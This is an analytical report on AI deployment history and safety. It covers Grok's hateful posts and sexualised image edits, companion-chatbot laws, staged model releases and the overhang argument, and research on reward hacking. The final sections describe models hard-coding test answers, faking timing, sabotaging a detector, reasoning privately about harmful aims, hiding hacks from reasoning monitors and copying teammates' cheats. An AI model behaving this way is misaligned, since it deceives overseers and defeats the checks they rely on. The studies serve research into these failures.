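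### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok answers people publicly on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and claimed that people with surnames such as Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, according to PolitiFact. xAI traced the posts to an update the night before that had accidentally restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

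xAI said it had found the cause by experimenting with the instructions, including removing parts of them. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

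This diagnosis is more specific than the one OpenAI gave for its April update, but xAI did not publish the experiments or say how much each line contributed. If the diagnosis is right, a developer can get engagement hacking without training on engagement. Williams and colleagues needed several rounds of feedback to make a chatbot harmful, whereas xAI did it overnight with a few sentences. Musk put more emphasis on users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

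The more immediate cause of Grok's praise for Hitler was a weak release process. Somebody had decided that Grok should be provocative and engaging, but that does not explain why old instructions could reach a public chatbot unnoticed. Its replies went wrong within a day, so running the update on a sample of real posts first would probably have exposed the problem. Nobody seems to have decided that Grok should praise Hitler, and no measured objective was directly involved.

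### Seconds of use and jealous companions

In spring 2025 Musk began spending much more time at xAI and pressing staff to make Grok more popular. In meetings he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The investigation draws on former employees and internal documents.

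That summer xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. The Post obtained the companions' instructions, under which Ani was to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion was to create a connection that would leave people "wanting more right now". Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews products for children, found that Grok rewarded regular use with relationship levels and special clothing for the companions, and sent notifications prompting users to continue sexual scenarios. Even companions meant for teenagers sometimes gave teen accounts explicit content after long use.

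De Freitas and colleagues could only guess why the apps they tested tried to keep people talking. For Ani, the cause is documented. Staff under pressure to raise engagement deliberately wrote possessiveness into its instructions. The active-seconds measure may have encouraged them to do so, but there is no public evidence that xAI trained any companion to maximise it. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from training and went against OpenAI's own guidelines.

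### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editing into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Users quickly began asking it to put real women into bikinis or sexual poses. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or over 11,000 an hour. It estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. A separate analysis of a single day, cited in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), found about 6,700 an hour. The two estimates cover different periods and may count different things.

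xAI first restricted image generation to paying customers. X then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes wherever such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the app. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. The abuse was visible, as expected of a deployment-led failure, and xAI could change the tool at any time, but it could not recall pictures that people had already saved and shared.

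The image editor did what users asked, and nothing suggests that training on engagement had taught it to undress people. The company already knew about the risk, so a missing test was not the main problem either. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A post about Grok undressing women had drawn more than 27 million views in June 2025. One person who worked on the image generator told the Post that requests to undress people had been common since that spring, and that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

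xAI also had few people whose job was to act on warnings. For most of 2025 its safety team had two or three members, while rivals had dozens, and staff at X struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. In a lawsuit reported in Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, which, if true, would mean the safety team was small by choice.

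xAI had also deliberately loosened its rules on sexual content. It originally told staff to skip such material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it allowed them to label nude images and trained Grok's audio features on explicit conversations. The best explanation for the image scandal is therefore a series of product decisions, which xAI made while trying to catch up with more popular chatbots and kept to despite warnings.

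The release coincided with a rise in downloads of Grok, which averaged 72% more per day in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same part of December. Some of that increase may have come from publicity, or from the new model Musk was promoting at the time.

In June 2026 The Information reported that two anonymous people who had recently worked at xAI estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar uses (quoted in Gruber, 2026). They may have been in a position to know, but xAI has published no figures to confirm this. Traffic is also not the same as users or revenue, since making a video involves far more data than answering a question. Grok's uses have changed since then. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said that its new agent for office and online tasks had 800,000 paying weekly users by October, with businesses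 the fastest-growing group, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026).

### The states' case against Grok

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to millions of new users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". He cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean somebody was under age. Jones also says that limiting the tool to paying customers only made the abuse profitable, and that X misled the public about its fixes. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and any resulting profits (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized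 images*).

xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok or on X. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. This is hard to square with the employee's estimate that Grok usually complied with requests to undress people, because users would then have had little need for clever tricks. But that estimate comes from one unnamed person. The suits do not add much independent evidence either, since, as Rankin notes, both rely heavily on earlier news reports. If they reach trial, internal messages could show what managers knew when they released the editor.

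### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. The operator must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

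An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision, so the final law covers disclosure and crisis response but leaves companies free to optimise for the time users spend chatting. New York's law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

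Washington state's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, comes closer to regulating engagement itself. It bans manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, such as praising them excessively to create attachment, or feigning loneliness or guilt when they try to leave. These are among the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The ban does not protect adults.

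China has gone further with its rules on human-like AI services, which its internet regulator first published as a draft in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. It also required a guardian's consent for minors to use AI for emotional companionship.

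A ban on designing for addiction would be easiest to enforce against a product like Ani, whose instructions state that aim. A violation would be much harder to prove against a company that only trained its model on session length and found that the model had become clingy. Rules about conversation also do little about a tool that digitally undresses strangers in photos, because the victims may never have used the chatbot.

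## ChatGPT's release and the models Google held back

The two engineers who founded Character.AI left Google because it would not release their chatbot. Several developers kept language models from the public between 2019 and 2022, and then ChatGPT surprised the public. People who favour early release often cite those years to support the overhang argument, that capabilities developers withhold build up and later reach society all at once.

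### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. It could write a page of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version about a twelfth of the size instead. OpenAI knew that other groups could build their own copies, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to agree on when to publish such models.

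In May OpenAI moved to what it called staged release, publishing a larger version every few months while outside researchers studied the risks. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The version released in May scored 6.07 out of 10, August's scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than August's version, OpenAI became more willing to release it, and did so in November. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

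By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. According to OpenAI, nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, partly because other developers had also chosen to withhold theirs. Withholding GPT-2 had delayed public access to a model of that size by a few months, but only because rivals cooperated.

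Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The lack of misuse is only weak evidence that they were right. GPT-2's writing may have been too unreliable to be of much use to a spammer, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that general AI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, was closely involved in the release and says that none of the caution rested on that belief (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In his view, releasing the model in steps and sharing the lessons of each was already iterative deployment. He fears that OpenAI's new account puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release. If Brundage is right, GPT-2 is a good example of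 a slower kind of iterative deployment rather than of the secrecy that the overhang argument warns about.

### Meena, LaMDA and the first Claude

Google's chatbot Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. By 2020 it had been trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations, and its team wanted at least a limited release like GPT-2's. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, a former product manager said in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business' reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

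Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. At a conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of LaMDA answering questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Staff also tested it in Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, but the public could not try it. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character.AI.

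Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. According to the engineer Blake Lemoine, it dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired Lemoine, who had published his conversations with the chatbot, and said his concerns had no merit.

Google had commercial reasons for caution too. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Google's executives feared that a similar incident would damage the search advertising business, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. A spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day. He may have been right, but a startup without a large advertising business had much less to lose.

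Google's decision to hold LaMDA back did not keep similar chatbots away from vulnerable people. LaMDA's inventors, frustrated by the decision, built another chatbot, and their new company made it available to users as young as 13.

Anthropic had fewer commercial reasons to wait. In the summer of 2022 it was a startup of about 50 people and had just trained the first Claude, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought was far more powerful than any chatbot he had seen. He held it back for more safety testing, partly because he feared that releasing it would start a race, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected he had been right to wait, but he called the question "not totally clear-cut".

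In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he called the decision a "one-time overhang" and said the world had probably gained a few months, while Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI. He was judging his own decision, and nobody can check what would have happened if Claude had come first, but his estimate is modest.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The chatbot came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family of models, which had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Developers could already pay to use related models in their own software. ChatGPT added training for conversation and a website that anyone could use.

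Users' approval played no part in that first training. Hired trainers wrote example conversations and ranked the model's replies, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their rankings. OpenAI admitted in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could state falsehoods convincingly and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. The model was also wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred long answers that looked thorough. On this point, OpenAI cited Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimisation against a reward model. ChatGPT therefore showed mild reward hacking before its public release.

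More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI had not expected this. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked there, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the staff worked on these models so much that they forgot how surprising they could be to outsiders.

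The dates suggest that OpenAI put its technology in front of the public much sooner than Google did, but no sooner than Anthropic.

| Model | When the developer had it | When the public could use it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| LaMDA | May 2021 or earlier | Early 2023, as Bard | Nearly 2 years |
| GPT-3.5 | Early 2022 | November 2022, as ChatGPT | 9 months |
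| Claude | Summer 2022 | March 2023 | 8 months |

The comparison is rough, since Google kept improving LaMDA and developers had access to GPT-3.5 models before ChatGPT. But it shows that the public can overlook a model that is already on sale. The public also took little notice of BlenderBot, a free chatbot that Meta released three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). If release is supposed to teach society what AI can do, people have to want to use the product, which gives developers a reason to loosen restrictions.

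### Bing and Bard

Google became less cautious within weeks. One of its AI teams was told in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported. Employees at Google and Meta warned that the pressure to move faster might push safety concerns aside, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Both companies' previews contained factual errors. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

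Some users had disturbing conversations in which Bing became aggressive, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats, as Fox Business reports. Some researchers guessed that Microsoft had trained Bing only to imitate example conversations, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. If they were right, Bing became hostile because its training was incomplete, not because of a pursuit of engagement.

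Haste explains these failures better than the training signal does. Google had spent years on research and held its chatbot back, but once a rival had a popular product, it took a risk it had earlier refused. Even so, it gave Bard to testers before the general public, and Pichai reminded staff that some of Google's best products had not been first to market. Microsoft quickly corrected the worst of Bing's behaviour, as one would expect of a deployment-led failure.

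### The case for releasing in steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that same February, OpenAI gave its reasons for continuing to release models. It argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because people and governments have time to understand the technology and regulate it. It also argued that developers can learn from weaker systems, where mistakes do less harm, and so avoid having only one chance to get a powerful system right. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without learning from real use.

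OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it added that it might give a risky model only to trusted users, or release tools the model had made but not the model itself. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how anyone would know when to take these steps. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compares the first statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

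Paul Christiano gave a more detailed version of the overhang argument in two online essays in 2023. He had led research at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, and critics said this work had brought danger closer by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they realised their mistake and rushed to invest. His second essay made a similar case for publishing what AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) can do.

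His reasoning starts from neglect. If few people work on something useful, such as agents, easy improvements pile up. When the money arrives, developers make all of them in a short time. Someone who speeds up this work today therefore uses up some of the improvements that would have caused a rush later. Christiano guessed that for every day by which such work brings powerful AI closer now, about half a day comes back later, though he thought anything from none to 0.9 of a day was reasonable. He also guessed that, for safety research, a later day is worth about twice as much as one now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and will work harder on them. With his central figures, the gain equals the loss:

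0.5 days returned × 2 = 1 day lost

Speeding up loses a full day if no time comes back, but it is a net gain if 0.9 of a day does, because that time is worth 1.8 days. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about speed itself. His confidence in publishing information about what AI can do came from a separate benefit, that governments and developers take more care when they have it. He guessed that publishing it did five to ten times as much good as the extra speed did harm.

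The argument is hard to apply to ChatGPT. Lost time is regained later only if the work that sped up had been lagging behind the rest. Christiano noted that if every part of AI development moves forward by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner. He thought faster progress in chips was especially unlikely to help regain time. ChatGPT attracted money to the whole industry, including chips, and Christiano himself said one could reasonably think that launching it had been very destructive.

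### How large the steps are

The size of each jump depends on how fast ability grows and how often the public gets a new model. If ability doubles every d months and a developer releases a model every t months, each release is

2^(t/d)

times as capable as the one before. Suppose that ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every four months. A developer that releases once a year presents the public with a jump of 2³, or 8 times. One that releases every three months presents it with jumps of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7 times. Both reach the same level by the end of the year, but the second gives people three chances to notice a problem on the way.

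The main objection is that release may shorten the doubling time, d, possibly to three months, because a popular product brings in money and rivals.

| Doubling time | Releases | Jump at each release | Total growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Yearly | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | Quarterly | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 3 months | Quarterly | 2 times | 16 times |

In the last case, the steps are still small, but after a year AI is twice as capable as it would otherwise have been. Suppose models become dangerous at 64 times today's ability. With four-month doubling and yearly releases, they reach that point in 24 months, and the public sees only one model before then, an eighth as capable as the dangerous one. With three-month doubling and quarterly releases, they reach it in 18 months, and the public sees five models first, the last of which is half as capable as the dangerous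 one.

Which schedule is safer depends on what safety work needs most. The slower one helps with passing laws and training inspectors, which take months whatever the models can do. The faster one would be better for researchers who need to study a nearly dangerous system before they can fix it, although they would have only three months with the last model before the dangerous one.

Nobody knows how much ChatGPT shortened the doubling time. Christiano guessed that without its launch powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him online, thought the delay would be nearer eight to 16 weeks, and worried even more that Microsoft and Google were now racing. If AI capability doubles every four months, a four-week lead makes AI about 1.2 times as capable on any given date, and a 16-week lead about 1.9 times. The table's faster schedule gains four months in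 its first year and more in each later year, so it is more pessimistic than either man's estimate. Both estimates are guesses by people who had thought about the question, and neither is based on a measurement.

The arithmetic is also based on ability being a single number that grows smoothly, but a model that is twice as good on average may have gained one dangerous skill all at once. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always differ so little from the previous ones.

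### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If holding a technology back usually led to a later jump, the history of other inventions should contain examples. In 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress, the technology's main ingredient kept improving, and progress then accelerated to catch up.

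Land speed records came closest to showing an overhang. Nobody set one between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Jet engines had improved in the meantime because air forces wanted them, and once private buyers could get them, records rose rapidly for two years. They did not quite return to the pre-war trend, and another pause followed. Fibre-optic cable capacity also stalled and then caught up, but for technical reasons, since the next generation of cable needed three inventions at once. Readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* discussed the navies between the world wars, of which only the American one showed anything similar.

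AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field that looks blocked. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly. One reader replied on AI Impacts that AI may differ from most technologies because what limits it could be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

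This search for historical examples tests the hardware version of the argument, in which a government halts AI development while chips improve. Google, however, kept improving LaMDA while hiding it from the public. ChatGPT's release would not appear as a jump on a graph of what the best models could do, because the sudden change was in what the public knew. The lack of examples is therefore a good reason to doubt that a pause would end in a burst of progress, but it is weak evidence about whether secrecy leads to surprises.

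### Whether developers act on what they learn

Iterative deployment improves safety only if the developer uses what it learns. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI far more capable than humans, resigned in May 2024 because he disagreed with the company's priorities, writing that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

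Leike had been competing with product teams for resources, so he was hardly neutral. But Nolan reports that half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. This supports Leike's complaint that safety came second. It doesn't show that products came first, because training the next model also uses a great deal of computing power.

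OpenAI's 2025 statement amounts to an answer to Leike's complaint, though it does not mention him. OpenAI argues there that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the company learns from each product how to make the next one safer. It did learn this way from the GPT-4o update two months later, when user complaints led it to test for sycophancy. But a company that learns mainly from its products' failures can neglect research that might have prevented them.

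### Slow adoption as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that AI's effects will be sudden, however developers release it. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, as *Lab vs. Life* explains. An invention changes little until people use it, and a hospital or bank must first retrain staff and change its procedures. On this view, a sudden eightfold increase in a model's capability would not change the world by as much or as quickly.

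The two Princeton researchers still oppose secrecy. Narayanan argued in slides for a World Bank conference that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur", because nobody else has had a chance to prepare. He would rather help people adopt AI and strengthen institutions such as the free press.

ChatGPT's 100 million users are compatible with this view, because trying a free chatbot takes a minute, while reorganising a company around one takes years. But slow adoption protects society only from harms that depend on adoption. A fraudster can use a new model without an institution's approval, and a teenager can become attached to a chatbot in weeks. Developers can also use their own models immediately, as some did in 2026 with models they were withholding from the public.

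### Which parts of the argument hold up

The history supports the claim that one developer cannot hold AI back for long. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 lasted nine months, and Anthropic's caution over Claude made little difference once OpenAI had a similar product. According to ITPro, Mustafa Suleyman, who later ran Microsoft's AI business, called Google's LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". Google's refusal to release it mainly affected which company surprised the public.

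ChatGPT's release is also good evidence that people can badly underestimate existing AI, and that one popular product can correct them almost overnight. The launch usefully alerted regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years, and he testified to the US Senate the following July. But the evidence that releasing AI starts a race is at least as strong. Google cited ChatGPT in its memo as the reason for changing course, and Amodei released Claude because he thought the race had already begun.

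The claim that releasing models in steps makes AI safer overall is still conjecture. Testing it would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without ChatGPT, and whether an earlier release of LaMDA would have led to a calmer response or just an earlier race. These years also don't show that a dangerous ability will first appear in a mild form that developers can learn from, since none of these models was capable enough to test that.

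The case for secrecy is no better supported. None of the withheld models caused the sudden, severe failure that people fear from research-led development, but GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude were probably too weak to cause one. The public had also been using ChatGPT for months by the time Bard and Claude came out.

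## Experiments on models that cheat in training

GPT-2 learned only from text, and LaMDA and the first Claude also learned from people's ratings. The strongest models today also train on huge numbers of problems that a program can mark, mostly in coding and mathematics. A research-led developer with no users can generate as many of these scores as its computers allow. If research-led development has a failure of its own, training on these scores is a natural place to look for it.

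### How a coding test rewards cheating

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that counts the prime numbers below a given number. Three tests check that the program returns 4 for 10, 8 for 20 and 25 for 100. A model that can't find a general method could write a program that recognises those three inputs and returns the expected answers. It would pass every test and be useless for any other number. Reinforcement learning would reward it as much as a real solution, because the reward depends only on passing the tests.

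Rare cheating can quickly become common when honest attempts seldom succeed. Suppose that on some hard problems, honest attempts pass 10% of the time, cheating passes 90% of the time, and the model starts by cheating in 2% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 98 honest ones and 18 cheats pass, so cheats make up about 16% of the attempts that earn a reward. If each new version imitated the rewarded attempts, the first would cheat 16% of the time, the second 62%, and the third 94%. On easy problems, where honest attempts also pass 90% of the time, cheating would stay at 2%.

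Real training changes a model more gradually, but task difficulty does seem to affect whether models cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark on which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

### Anthropic's experiment with its own training tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They started with a pre-trained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real Claude models and knew to be exploitable. One trick was to end the program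 early with a signal that it had succeeded.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned privately about a harmful aim and then gave a friendly reply. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of trials. It also cooperated with people who had malicious plans.

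Ordinary safety training on chat replies made the model behave well in conversation but not in longer tasks it did on its own. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved. Three remedies worked better: stopping the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of character that breaks rules only if it cheats without permission. Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the method works, and that later work has found gaps in it.

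The model had help finding the cheats, so the experiment was less natural than its title suggests. Other researchers later trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on unfamiliar coding tasks, but they showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Cheating on one kind of test therefore seems to spread readily to similar tests, but whether it leads to sabotage depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

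### How often models cheat

The first detailed measurements of cheating by released models came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, METR asked o3 to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. The model's program found the correct answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

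On a large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that cheating was easier on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

o3 did not cheat because it misunderstood the tasks. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, it planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences mean little, but the added instructions clearly didn't solve the problem. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with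 more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the same way.

Cheating remained common in some 2026 tests. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known coding benchmark. That model classified 63% of the successful solutions as coming from looking up a known answer. Such cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks, and did not consider the results a sound measure of the model's abilities.

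The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

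| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, at least on tests like these. But a model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

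Cheats are hard to count. When METR searched the same set of runs in two ways, each method missed cases that the other caught. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants ways to cheat in the tasks and has software detect when a model uses one.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models often state in their written reasoning that they are about to cheat. Developers could penalise such statements during training, but METR warned in 2025 that punishing the cheating a monitor can see might teach models to cheat less visibly. Something like this has since happened by accident at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts in one training run also affected the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

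Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs fairly reflect the real number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have about quadrupled, while a developer counting incriminating words would have seen a large improvement. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with talk of cheating used as a proxy for cheating.

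The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because cheating often grows during training anyway.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

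A model can also pick up cheating from other agents after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with coding problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. In the prime-number example, this would be like the third test having 26 as its expected answer instead of 25. The instructions told agents not to write a program to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as described.

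Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read the programs their teammates had submitted, labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

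Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, and the record also shows agents a program that works. The evidence supports both. A single sentence saying that programs that pass the tests are accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had no teammate to copy. But permission cannot explain why agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

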